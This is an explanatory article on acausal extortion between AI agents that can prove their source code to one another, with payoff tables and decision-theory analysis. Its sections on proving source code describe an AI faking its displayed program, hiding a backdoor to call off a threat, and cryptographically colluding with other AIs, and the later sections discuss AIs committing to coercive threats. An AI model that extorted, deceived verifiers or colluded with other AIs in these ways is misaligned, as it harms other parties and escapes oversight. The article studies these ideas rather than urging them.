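# Acausal extortion between agents that can prove their source code to each other

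## What is acausal extortion?

Acausal extortion is extortion that works because the extorter and the target each reason about the other's program, without any message passing between them. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to the branch of game theory in which the players are programs that can read one another. Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where writers use "extortion" and "blackmail" interchangeably. The forum question *Is acausal extortion possible?*, for example, defines "acausal extortion (or blackmail)" as a single thing. "Extortion" is the better word, because outside the forum "blackmail" usually means a threat to reveal damaging information, and the arguments do not depend on secrets.

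### Ordinary extortion

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. She still has to give Bob a reason to believe her, because once he has refused, pressing the button only makes her $500 poorer.

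Now take a harsher case. An extorter, X, and a target, V, hold 100 units of resources each. X demands 99 of V's units and threatens a war that would leave both with nothing. X's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | X keeps the peace | X goes to war |
|---|---|---|
| V refuses | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| V pays 99 | 199, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going to war always leaves X worse off. X gets 0 if it fights, but if it does nothing, it gets 100 when V has refused to pay and 199 when V has paid. If V knows these payoffs and expects X to do what is best for X at the time, V refuses and keeps everything.

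Suppose V thinks X will fight after a refusal with probability *p*. Refusing then brings V 100(1 − *p*) on average and paying brings 1 for certain, so V should pay only if *p* is above 0.99. (For a demand of *d* units the threshold is *d*/100, so a small demand needs a much less credible threat than a large one.) The same calculation for Bob gives a threshold of 0.1. X also takes a risk if it has made war after a refusal unavoidable, because it ends with 199 if V pays and 0 if V refuses. Leaving V alone would have given X 100, so the threat is worth making only if V gives in with a probability above 100/199, slightly more than one half.

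By ordinary standards, X's extortion scheme is terrible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that extortion works well only when the extorter could gain much more than it risks, the target could lose much more by resisting than it could win, and the threatened act would hurt the target much more than the extorter. Alice's scheme meets all three conditions, but X's meets none. X risks 100 to gain 99, and war would hurt it exactly as much as V. By resisting, V saves 99 units if the threat is a bluff and loses 1 if it isn't. The scheme can work only if V has almost no doubt that X will carry out the threat, which is why so much of the argument depends on proof of source code.

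### Winning by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how an agent might remove that doubt. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) singled out threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. The threatener does have an incentive to *bind* himself to carry out such a threat if he thinks it may succeed, because he never has to act on it if it does. A commitment, in this sense, is anything that fixes how an agent will act later, even when the act has become contrary to the agent's interests.

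In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so he won't believe the buyer who says $16,000 is his limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that requires him to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can now only accept $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself.

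Schelling (1980) gives a purer case in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two parachutists have landed some distance apart and need to meet, but neither likes walking. One of them announces his position over the radio, adds that his transmitter works but his receiver does not, and says he will wait where he is. The other has to do all the walking, because even if he has an excellent argument for meeting halfway, he cannot deliver it. The first man is better off with a broken receiver than a working one, which would have left him open to persuasion.

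Schelling also saw weak points in both tricks. The seller of the house can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If two people each commit by letter before the other's letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible positions and make no sale. The threat and the commitment also both have to reach the target. A kidnapper who cannot contact the family will get no ransom, so a potential victim may be able to deter a threat by becoming unreachable before anybody makes it. Acausal extortion is supposed to work even if no message reaches the target.

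### The program as the commitment

People bind themselves with contracts, reputations and bets, none of which is very reliable. *Conditional Recall* (2025), in a review of commitment devices, notes that contracts leave cases out and cost money to enforce, while reputations need accurate monitoring and patient players. An agent doesn't need such devices if its program already determines what it will do. If X's program contains the rule "go to war if V refuses", then X will go to war if V refuses, and there is no third party V could pay to release X from the rule. X can change its mind only if its program contains a procedure for doing so, and anyone reading the program can find that procedure too.

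This requires that V can read the text and that the text does not change. *Conditional Recall* points out that commitment by source code has problems when others cannot inspect all of the code, or when its owner can change it after they inspect it.

Most of the formal work on mutually readable programs is about cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a program called CliqueBot for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer that both cooperate. CliqueBot cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, byte for byte. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate in a single round, where standard game theory predicts that both defect. Unfortunately, mutually readable code also helps extorters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents able to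 make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats. Its example is ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the data after payment. An extorter must convince its target both that it will do harm if refused and that it will hold back if paid. X can easily meet the second condition, since it would lose 199 units and gain nothing by going to war after payment.

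A program can also make its conduct depend on the other agent's program, which a broken radio does not allow. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) defines an absolute commitment as an irrevocable one that can depend on what other agents have committed to. For two players, the paper describes an algorithm that finds the outcomes the first player to commit can threaten the other into accepting, then picks the one the first player likes best. For X and V, the worst available threat leaves V with 0, so V will accept anything above 0. In whole units, X's favourite of these outcomes leaves V with 1, which is where the figure of 99 comes from.

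### A threat that nobody sends

Now take the message away. X and V are far apart, no signal has passed between them, and each is somehow able to work out the other's program. Before X settles on a rule for its own conduct, it can go through the rules open to it and deduce V's best reply to each one:

| X's rule | V's best reply | Result (X, V) |
|---|---|---|
| Never fight | Refuse | 100, 100 |
| Fight whatever V does | None is better than another | 0, 0 |
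| Fight only if V pays | Refuse | 100, 100 |
| Fight only if V refuses | Pay | 199, 1 |

X writes the fourth rule into its program. V studies that program from where it is, deduces that refusal leads to war and payment doesn't, and pays. X has not announced the threat, and V would gain nothing by smashing its receiver, because V learned of the threat by its own reasoning.

The weak point is the assumption in the middle column that V treats X's rule as fixed and chooses its best response. Suppose instead that V's program refuses every such demand, and that X has to treat this policy as fixed. Fighting after a refusal gives X nothing and leaving V alone gives it 100, so X has no reason to adopt the threat. Each agent does well if the other adapts. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents with visible source code who can simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious solution even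 there. At first sight, it is just as plausible that the extorter foresees a refusal and gives up as that the target foresees a commitment and gives in.

Another objection is that the reasoning would never end, because X is examining a program that examines X. If each agent simulated the other in full, each simulation would contain another. The mathematician Andrew Critch, whom *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length, argues that the agents don't need to simulate each other. They can instead write short proofs about each other, and certain theorems of logic let them complete these proofs without an infinite regress. This answers the objection, but it doesn't settle which agent adapts to the other.

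### Apart for a time, or for good

The word "acausal" covers two situations that writers on the subject often fail to distinguish. In one, the agents commit themselves while out of contact and meet later. For example, X and V might be AI systems built by civilisations at different stars, and X might adopt its threat centuries before their ships come into range. Once they meet, a war or a handover of resources would be an ordinary causal event, and V would pay because refusing would cause X to attack. The acausal part is X's earlier decision whether to adopt the threat, which V's character affected even though V could send nothing to X at the time.

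In the other situation the agents never meet, perhaps because they are so far apart that light from one will never reach the other. X cannot invade and V cannot hand anything over, so X would have to threaten to do something in its own region that V would hate to have happen anywhere, and V would have to comply by doing something in its own region that X values from a distance. Neither would ever observe whether the other had kept its side. The payoffs in the table do not apply to this case without much more argument.

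Whether the two agents will ever meet matters for the best-known objection to acausal extortion. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who did much to start the discussion, as saying that an extorter would most like its target to believe the threat without having to carry it out. The target, V, therefore needs very strong knowledge of the extorter, X, before the threat can work. If they are going to meet, V may get the chance to inspect what X has become, but otherwise V has only its own deductions. The essay is addressed to people who fear that some future AI is already extorting them, and it argues that humans cannot model such an AI nearly well enough for this to work. One commenter accepts that argument but still worries about extortion between AIs, which may not have the same limitation.

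### Four ways of choosing

Whether V pays, and whether X expects it to, depends on how each of them makes decisions. Newcomb's problem is the usual way to show how decision methods differ. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already examined the agent. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

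*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose physical effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box. If the box is full with probability *p*, taking it alone brings $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both brings $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both, and nearly always finds the closed box empty. But if it learns about the predictor before the prediction is made, changing its own program would *cause* the predictor to fill the box. In *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky concludes that a self-modifying CDT agent would rewrite itself to take one box if it considered beforehand that it might face the problem, and he calls access to one's own source code "a cheap method of precommitment". Extorters can use this method just as easily.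 A CDT agent that cannot alter itself would never carry out X's threat, and V could work this out, but one that can alter itself might become an agent that would. A CDT agent in V's position pays once it is sufficiently sure that refusing would lead to war.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, given what the act is evidence for. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that learns it has taken only the closed box should expect $990,000, and one that learns it has taken both should expect $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only the closed box, though it does not believe that its choice causes the money to be there.

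*Logical decision theories* (LDT) include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. The predictor worked out what the algorithm would do, so the output "take one box" appears in both the prediction and the act, and the agent gets the million. EDT also recommends taking one box, but it does so because it counts every correlation between an act and the state of the world, while LDT counts only those that come from the algorithm itself. Both theories can give V reason to refuse. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, such agents refuse if doing so makes it sufficiently less likely that X, foreseeing the refusal, would have threatened V at all, even where a simple comparison of payoffs favours giving in.

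*Updatelessness* means following the policy that looked best before the agent made its observations, even after making them. If the closed box had a glass lid and the agent could see the million inside, an ordinary EDT agent would take both boxes, since its choice could give it no further evidence about the contents. An updateless agent would still leave the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the box full. Updateless decision theory includes this feature by definition, but one can also add it to EDT. For V, the observation might be that X has already committed itself to war. An updateless V may ignore such evidence if refusing looked like the better policy before V knew anything about X. The blackmail problems in decision theory are meant to test whether ignoring it is wise or stubborn.

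### Threats and offers

A policy of refusing threats is useful only to an agent that can recognise threats, which it cannot do from the payoffs alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* remarks that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since in both cases the parties haggle over a sum that leaves each better off than a breakdown would. Suppose that X and V could produce 100 new units by working together, and that X commits to walking away unless it gets 99. V can then have 1 new unit or none, the same payoffs it would have faced under the threat of war.

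The two cases differ in how refusing would leave V relative to the baseline, meaning what would have happened anyway. Refusing a threat would leave V worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer would not. X's demand comes with a threat because war would take V from 100 to 0. The hard bargain over the new units is greedy, but V keeps its 100 either way. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly defines trade as improving on the "default option" for both sides, and extortion as involving an act that would push the target below it. The essay describes the notion of a default as vague, and gives one possible reading, which is what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility.

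That reading gives odd results even among humans. Some countries punish people who fail to help a stranger in an emergency. A pure egoist's default is to walk past, so by the definition the law extorts help from him, as the essay points out. Yet most people regard such laws as legitimate and benefit from them. Whether a threat counts as extortion seems to depend partly on shared expectations about who owes what to whom, and two agents from different stars may have none in common.

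Extortion is harder to distinguish from an ordinary offer when programs can rewrite themselves. Suppose X alters itself so that it enjoys war and would attack V if V did nothing. War is now what X would do if it were maximising its own utility, so the demand for 99 units becomes an offer of peace in exchange for payment. The natural fix is to move the baseline further back and ask what X would have done, including how it would have altered itself, if it had expected V never to pay. By that test, X's taste for war is part of the threat if X acquired it to get paid, but not if X's makers gave it that taste for their own reasons. V then has to know why X's program is the way it is, and reading the program may not be enough to tell.

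## How could one agent prove its source code to another?

Before V pays 99 units, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure that X will fight after a refusal. Besides reading a program that contains that rule, V needs to know that a machine running the program would go to war, and that this is the program that controls X's weapons.

Countries have a similar problem. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who studies games between programs at Carnegie Mellon University, compares a constitution to an algorithm. He treats "We don't negotiate with terrorists" as a line in a country's source code. Anyone can read a constitution, but predicting how the courts will apply it to a new case is harder, and in some countries it has little to do with who holds power.

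### Text, behaviour and control

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its source code will produce a given behaviour. This is less of an obstacle here, because X wants V to understand the rule and can write it as simply as possible.

X may not follow simple rules, though. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino points out that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, a huge array of numbers produced by training. V could have a perfect copy of those numbers and still be unable to prove what X would do after a refusal. One commenter doubts that this will still be true of superintelligences far into a period of rapid self-improvement. Oesterheld wonders which programs anyone could prove things about in practice, and Filan suggests that the proofs in this literature stand in for good beliefs, which may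 fall short of proof. Such beliefs would be enough for X, since V only has to be sufficiently sure.

An agent also has to prove that the program it shows is the one controlling it, which is harder. *Proof of Collusion*, a set of admittedly unfinished notes on how AIs might use cryptography to cooperate, includes an objection from a commenter, Nisan Stiennon. Suppose an AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its partner does, shows it to the partner and says "this is my source code". The partner confirms that the program works as described, and cooperates. The AI then defects, which it can do because the program never controlled it.

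An extorter has even more reason to try this trick. Here is what X gets if it really runs the program that fights after a refusal, and what it gets if it only displays one:

| | V pays 99 | V refuses |
|---|---|---|
| X runs the program | 199 | 0 |
| X only displays it | 199 | 100 |

Merely displaying the program is never worse for X than running it, and is 100 units better if V refuses. So if V can't tell whether X is running the program, it should expect that X isn't. LessWrong readers noticed the same weakness in Schelling's story of the parachutist with the broken receiver, who would do just as well by pretending it was broken. One reader replied that the other man may walk to him anyway, since walking is better than never meeting. V has no such reason to comply, because even a slight doubt that X is running the program makes refusing the better choice.

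### A device that watches the rewrite

In a LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem, one participant described how an agent X might use a "proof of control" to prove its source code to another agent, V. Both agents watch the construction of a secure recording device, so V knows it is reliable and X knows it isn't a bomb. V gives the device to X. X rewrites itself into the program it wants to prove while the device records the change, then hands the device back.

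This deals with Stiennon's objection if the device can see all of X, but it also gives V plenty of warning. The same participant pointed out that even a CDT agent in V's position could modify itself at any time before handing over the device. V could become an agent that never pays, and if X can work this out, X gets 0 by carrying out its plan and 100 by dropping it. V could also keep the device. The participant concluded that the threat needs a proof that gives the receiver no advance notice. They didn't know of one, but acknowledged that this was no evidence that none exists.

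A recording also shows only what X was at one moment. The forum question *How could AIs see each other's source code* asks both how a system could prove what it is running now and how it could prove what it will run in the future. In one answer, Max H points out that what a machine is running is an empirical matter, which an observer can investigate like any other. V might attach instruments to X's processor, copy the contents of its memory, reconstruct the program and prove things about it. Max H concedes that attaching such instruments is not very realistic with the hardware AI systems generally use, and that the whole problem is hard and unsolved.

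In another answer, PaulK proposes regular audits. X would keep detailed logs, and V could arrive at any time to check that they fit both the program and X's observed behaviour. V could use the logs to confirm that X is running the program, but not to rule out that X is running something else as well. For that, V would need to know how much computing power X has and use up whatever the program doesn't need. If X's machines can do 1,000 operations a second and the program needs 600, V could set X puzzles with easily checked answers that take the other 400, leaving no computing power for a hidden program that calls off the war.

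A critic in the same discussion replies that X might solve the puzzles by a faster method than V knows of, or get more out of its hardware than V thinks possible. X would also be exposed while all its spare capacity was busy. PaulK accepts this and says he was thinking of something like a feudal lord who gives his vassals busywork so they have no time to plot. But if V were X's lord, X could hardly extort anything from it.

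Timing can help V check what hardware X is using. In another scheme from LessWrong, V sends X a bundle of code that unpacks itself in ten seconds, but only if it runs directly on a particular chip. The code then generates a secret and uses it to begin an encrypted exchange with V. If the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the chip would have taken 20, V can conclude that its code is running on the real chip. This inference fails if X has tampered with the chip's manufacture or has a simulator faster than any known one.

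All of these methods need V's help. Two agents that want to trade have a reason to help each other, because both gain if the proof succeeds. But V gains nothing from a proof that X will attack it, so it has no reason to lend the device, inspect the logs or send the code.

### Working out the program from physics

The participant who first raised the threat in the Newcomb discussion suggested that V could learn X's source code without any contact between them. If V were powerful enough, it might work out the laws of physics and the universe's initial state, simulate everything up to X's creation, and read X's program from the simulation. V might do this even with no particular interest in X, because its way of making decisions involves modelling the world in such detail.

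This would deal with the question of control, because the simulation would contain X and everything X later did, including any forgery. It would also avoid the problem of advance notice, since X wouldn't have to approach V.

One objection is that quantum mechanics appears to supply truly random events, which probably happen naturally. The laws and the initial conditions would then fix only the probabilities of different histories, and V would find many possible Xs instead of one. The inference would be weaker but still useful. Suppose nine in ten of the agents that might have arisen at X's star would fight after a refusal. That isn't enough to make V pay 99, but V should pay any demand below 90. So an extorter might still do well by asking for less, even if V can only guess at what it is.

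Another objection is that simulating the universe wouldn't tell V where in it V is. V would get a list of all the places that fit its observations, and the neighbours might be quite different from one place to the next. The simulation would give V the best prediction possible from what it already knew, but no new evidence. The proposer accepted this point. The proposal assumes a universe in which superintelligent AIs would naturally have enough evidence to infer each other's programs, which the proposer thought quite plausible but by no means certain.

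V would also be computing the history of the universe with a small part of the universe's matter, so it would have to leave almost everything out. It could still learn a lot about what kinds of agents tend to arise, but it is much less clear whether such a simplified computation would include X's threat. X has to guess whether it would before deciding if the threat is worth adopting.

### Sending a negotiator

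An agent might not have to reveal its own code. In another LessWrong exchange, about whether superintelligent AIs could trust each other, one participant proposed that each AI write a separate program to negotiate for it. The negotiators would meet in a neutral arena, read each other's code and reach a verdict, and the arena would release only the verdict. The agents themselves could remain inscrutable. Each would have reason to send an easily understood negotiator that faithfully pursued its interests, and even humans could take part.

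Oesterheld thinks something similar could really happen as people delegate decisions to AI. He told Filan that a charity, for example, might publish the program it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. The behaviour of a small, single-purpose program is far easier to establish than that of a whole mind.

The proposer said the main difficulty was getting everyone to respect the verdict. An opponent replied that nobody would, because there was no neutral party to punish cheats. Each AI would send a negotiator that knew nothing of its real aims, collect whatever concessions it could get, and then break the agreement. The proposer answered that discussing any protocol is pointless if the parties are going to ignore its results, and that an AI might learn whether others will respect a verdict the same way it learns anything else.

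This is a serious gap for the extorter. Suppose X's negotiator demands 99 units and threatens war, V's negotiator refuses, and the verdict is war. X must then choose between obeying the verdict and getting 0, and ignoring it and keeping its 100. V still doesn't know which X would choose, because the arena has proved only what X's negotiator would do.

If X and V can't verify each other's source code, they could replace themselves with a single successor. They would agree on its design, watch each other build it, transfer all their resources to it and shut down. To make it safe to go first, they can program the successor to act exactly as X would have if V fails to transfer its resources, and vice versa. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code* argues that a construction site whose surroundings neither side controls is much easier to check than the inside of a rival. A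 critic replies that this brings back the original problem, since either party could secretly build a second agent or fail to shut down.

The scheme is also meant for agents that stand to gain from merging. If X has already adopted its threat before the talks begin, a successor told to act as X would have acted will also go to war with a V that refuses X's demand.

### Proving one property and hiding the rest

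Cryptography might let X prove the one fact that V needs while keeping the rest of its program secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Proof of Collusion* combines zero-knowledge proofs with probabilistically checkable proofs, which let a reader check a few random bits and be confident that the whole proof is valid. In its procedure, two AIs agree on terms, then each analyses its own network and produces a formal proof that it will keep its commitments. This proof is likely to be enormous, so the AI converts it into a probabilistically checkable one, and may use a zero-knowledge protocol so that the other AI learns nothing more.

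Nobody knows how to do the analysis step, and a commenter on the notes expects formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard. The procedure also doesn't resolve Stiennon's objection, which was to this exact scheme. He thinks an AI could prove it *is* the program it has described by combining measures such as processor areas that outsiders can't tamper with, a secure start-up process, audits of the factories that made the chips, and checkable proofs about the chips' design. But an agent at another star would have trouble auditing X's factories.

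Reading a program's source code also doesn't always reveal how it can behave. According to *Proof of Collusion*, an AI that rewrites itself might add a backdoor, a hidden way to change its behaviour, that is practically impossible to find even with great computing power. X could then show V a program that goes to war after a refusal, but keep a hidden way to call the war off. If V held firm, X would again get 100 instead of 0. The notes suggest letting the other AI retrain the suspect one under encryption, which might remove a backdoor without exposing anything, but an extorter would be unlikely to let its victim retrain it.

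A different protocol, also from LessWrong, gives V an active part. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose V wants to show X that it is trustworthy, perhaps because the two are considering a trade:

1. V encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to X.
2. X runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The checker outputs 1 if V's code has the agreed property and 0 if not, and signs the output with X's key. All of this stays encrypted, so X can't read it yet.
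3. X sends the result to V, which decrypts it, makes sure that it contains only a 1 or a 0 and a signature, and sends it back.

V can't forge X's signature, so X knows the answer came from its own checker. X has learned a single bit about V. The protocol's author said this kind of encryption needs too much computation to be practical, and treated whether V really runs the code it sent as a separate problem.

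### What disclosure gives away

Even a one-bit answer can help X extort V. V can check that the answer is a 1 or a 0, but not which question it answers. X might have asked "Would V pay 99 units if I threatened war?" instead of "Is V trustworthy?" V would then have decrypted the answer and sent it to its own extorter. If X may repeat the procedure, it can ask whether V would pay 50 units, then 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and keep narrowing the range. Seven such questions are enough to find the largest whole number of units that V would pay.

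According to the essay that introduced the protocol, an agent would want to keep this number secret. A reputation for never giving in to threats deters them, but most agents with one would make an exception if the stakes were high enough. If someone could plausibly destroy the planet and wanted £100 not to, paying would be sensible. Ideally, an agent would therefore look as though it would never pay while being willing to pay in an emergency. An agent whose source code is open to inspection can't do this, and an extorter can set its demand just inside the agent's limit.

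Revealing other details is also dangerous. A real agent can only approximate its decision theory, and may stop calculating after a certain number of steps. An opponent that knows this number could construct a situation just complicated enough to make the agent blunder. X also takes risks when it proves its threat. If X's program calls off the war when a certain instrument registers payment, V learns which instrument's reading to fake.

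Oesterheld gives the stock market as an example of the same caution. Programs already trade against each other there, but trading is close to zero-sum, so firms don't show competitors how their programs work. Openness is more common where one side sets the rules, as when an auctioneer publishes the algorithm that will choose the winner. Game theorists analyse such cases as *Stackelberg* games, in which one player moves first and the other makes its best reply. Showing one's program amounts to moving first, which helps an agent whose program demands 99 units and hurts one whose program pays them. Whether V could reveal its program only on certain conditions is a question for the theory of program games.

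### A proof the target cannot refuse

The methods that need V's help fail for extortion because V can refuse to help. In a LessWrong discussion of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, one commenter considered an AI that can prove its source code without the receiver's help, where the receiver can't credibly deny having received the proof. The commenter argued that the AI should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair agreement in its own favour and then send the proof. On this argument, if the AI does so first, the other side has no choice but to accept.

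The commenter distinguished two imaginary devices. With the unilateral device, X types in a program, and the device sends it to V with a 1 if it is really X's program and a 0 if it isn't. V can't avoid learning of X's commitment. With the consensual device, X and V each type in a program, and both get a 1 only if the two texts are identical and really are X's program. X can't use this device to force a commitment on V, because V can decline to type anything. The commenter thought fair agreements between programs were possible only if consensual proof exists and unilateral proof doesn't.

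Another participant objected that one party might arrange to be away when the 1 arrives, leaving the two with different beliefs about whether the proof had succeeded. The proposed fix was to have the programs exchange random ones and zeros over a secure channel, with each trusting the other only after receiving a fixed number of ones. A cheater would have to cut the channel at exactly the right moment without being able to read the traffic, and requiring more ones would make this less likely to succeed.

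Denying receipt of the proof helps V only if X's program responds to the denial. Suppose X fights everyone who doesn't pay, including those who never learned of the threat. The threat is still worth making if slightly more than half of all targets pay, so X can ignore excuses and still benefit if proofs nearly always arrive and recipients usually pay. If X's program instead spares anyone who may not have received the proof, V can avoid a fight by appearing not to have looked at it.

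The original argument depends on the assumption that informed targets will pay. It presumes that the receiver follows CDT, and so treats X's commitment as a fact about the world and makes the best of it. One critic replied that this is a reason to reject CDT, and added that two selfish CDT agents able to bind themselves would generally end up sabotaging each other. For example, if X and V both commit to war unless they get 99 of the other's units, both end with nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the first AI might already know that most others would refuse an unfair deal even if refusing meant their own destruction. In that case it has no reason to propose one, however well it can prove its source code.

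## Why would an agent created earlier have the advantage?

The claim that an older agent could extort a younger one comes from a LessWrong discussion about the merits of causal decision theory (CDT), which is also the source of the recording device and simulated universe examples. One participant asked why a CDT agent that can rewrite itself wouldn't become a timeless decision theorist, since it can understand both theories and calculate which does better. The reply was that the agent would use CDT for the calculation, so it would see no way for the rewrite to affect a box that Newcomb's predictor had already filled or left empty.

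A CDT agent that rewrote itself would take the world as it stood just before the rewrite as given, and one person asked whether that was really so bad, since the agent would handle everything after that point well. A critic of CDT answered that such an agent would be vulnerable to extortion by any AI that existed earlier and could prove its source code.

The critic was thinking of alien AIs. The first AI on Earth might easily dominate everything built here after it, but AIs elsewhere in the universe could still be older. When asked what the aliens might do before humanity's AI existed, the critic described the threat that X makes to V. The aliens could alter themselves so that, if they ever met an AI descended from a CDT agent, they would start a war unless it gave them 99 per cent of its resources. They would do this even if the war destroyed both sides.

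### What a CDT agent can fix by rewriting itself

CDT allows agents to make commitments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent in Newcomb's problem should commit to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction.

Commitments against threats work the same way. Suppose V is a CDT agent that comes into existence and rewrites itself in year 0. It knows that it may meet X one day, and considers two possibilities:

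| When X chooses its rule | How V reasons in year 0 | What V's new program does |
|---|---|---|
| Year 50, after reading V's new program | If the program refuses, X will see no point in threatening, and V will keep 100 instead of 1 | Refuses |
| 1,000 years before V exists | X has either adopted the threat or it hasn't. If it has, paying leaves V with 1 and refusing leaves it with 0 | Pays |

V therefore becomes an agent that refuses the threats its rewrite could have prevented and gives in to the rest. X can predict long before year 0 that a CDT agent would do this, so it adopts the threat, waits for V to appear, and collects 99 units.

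V turns into what is usually called *Son-of-CDT*, the agent that a CDT agent would build or become. It assumes it cannot influence anything settled before the change. On later problems it behaves much like an LDT agent. For example, it cooperates with copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Another LessWrong discussion shows how odd the cut-off can look. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people very well, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays a much larger sum, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 after tails. An agent that expects this game should commit to paying. Suppose a programmer writes an AI, and the AI learns that the coin landed tails. If Omega started the game after the programmer wrote the AI, the AI pays. But if Omega had already started the game with the programmer, an AI that takes the past as given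 keeps the $100, even though the money and the odds are the same.

X also doesn't need to be older than V, as long as it chooses its rule before V's rewrite can affect it. V cares only about what its rewrite can cause, and no influence travels faster than light. If V rewrites itself in year 0 and X is 1,000 light years away, the rewrite can't affect X before year 1000. An X built in year 500 would be younger than V, but V would still treat any threat X adopted before year 1000 as a fact it couldn't have changed. Participants in a later LessWrong discussion argued similarly that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with copies that its commitment can causally affect, but not with copies it can't affect.

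The participant who defended taking the past as given pointed out that it seems to avoid Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Son-of-CDT, a CDT agent's successor, would have no reason to punish anyone for that, because their choices were already fixed when it was created. It would still be exposed to threats from agents created earlier.

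### Who adapts to whom

V is weak because it treats X's rule as fixed and chooses its best response to it. If X chooses first, it threatens war and gets 199, while V gets 1.

Now let V choose first, and let X read V's program before choosing its own:

| V's rule | X's best reply | Result (X, V) |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | Make no threat | 100, 100 |
| Pay only if X would otherwise fight | Threaten war | 199, 1 |
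| Always pay | Take the money without a threat | 199, 1 |

V picks the first rule and keeps everything. The agent that chooses first gets the best result available to it, and reversing the order moves 99 units from one agent to the other.

The two outcomes also appear in an ordinary payoff table, in which neither agent moves first:

| | V never pays | V pays if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| X threatens war | 0, 0 | 199, 1 |
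| X makes no threat | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

Two combinations are stable, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its rule alone: X threatens and V pays, or X makes no threat and V never pays. The first is more stable, because each agent would lose by changing. In the second, V would do equally well with either rule as long as X makes no threat, and if there were even a small chance of X threatening by mistake, V would do better to pay. So a V that takes X's behaviour as given has a slight reason to drop its refusal, and once it does, X has a large reason to threaten. If both commit before learning anything about each other, they may end up in the top left corner with nothing.

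An agent that exists first has the advantage only if its program leaves nothing for the other agent to exploit. One LessWrong participant imagined a game in which an agent submits an AI to play against AIs that run timeless decision theory and can't modify themselves. If it submits another timeless AI, they all cooperate and its AI gets a payoff of 5. If it submits a CDT AI, the others still conclude that they should cooperate, but its AI defects and gets 6. Even a timeless decision theorist would submit the CDT AI. Existing first put the timeless AIs at a disadvantage, because the newcomer could predict their reasoning and exploit it.

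Age helps X only because it gives X more opportunity to commit before it has to take V's program into account. If X's program said "look at V's program, then do whatever is best for X", X would gain nothing from being a million years old. If it found that V never gives in to extortion, it would leave V alone. Writers on the subject describe this kind of priority as an order in *logical time*, which may differ from chronological order.

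### Wouldn't any agent pay?

A defender of CDT in the original discussion didn't see what was special about CDT here. The defender said the aliens could make the same threat against an AI descended from an updateless agent, designed by either of the two people arguing, or based on any idea ever mentioned on LessWrong. The defender *hoped* that all these AIs would hand over 99 per cent of their resources if the extorter could prove its source code and that war would be worse.

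Once V faces a proven threat, the defender is right about the payoffs. An agent that refuses at that point gives up its last unit to uphold a policy that has already failed to protect it.

The critic replied by returning to the moment when X decides whether to adopt the threat. Against a CDT agent, X can be certain that the threat has a high expected value. Against an updateless agent, the value might be low, because that agent would account for the logical correlation between its decision and X's prediction of it. The critic said "might" because nobody had fully specified updateless decision theory.

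A calculation shows how much correlation V needs. Let *a* be the probability that X adopts the threat if V's policy is to pay, and *b* the probability if V's policy is to refuse. The two policies then bring V, on average:

- Paying: 100 − 99*a*
- Refusing: 100 − 100*b*

Refusing is better if *b* is less than 0.99*a*. For example, if V's refusal lowers the chance of a threat from 50 to 40 per cent, refusing brings V 60 units on average and paying brings 50.5. Even a reduction to 49 per cent would be enough, because X demands so much that paying is almost as bad for V as war. If X demanded only 10 units, V's refusal would have to make the threat less than a tenth as likely.

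A CDT agent treats *a* and *b* as equal for threats adopted before its rewrite, because nothing it does in year 0 can physically change what X did earlier. Paying therefore always looks better to it than refusing, however accurately X predicted the agent's choice.

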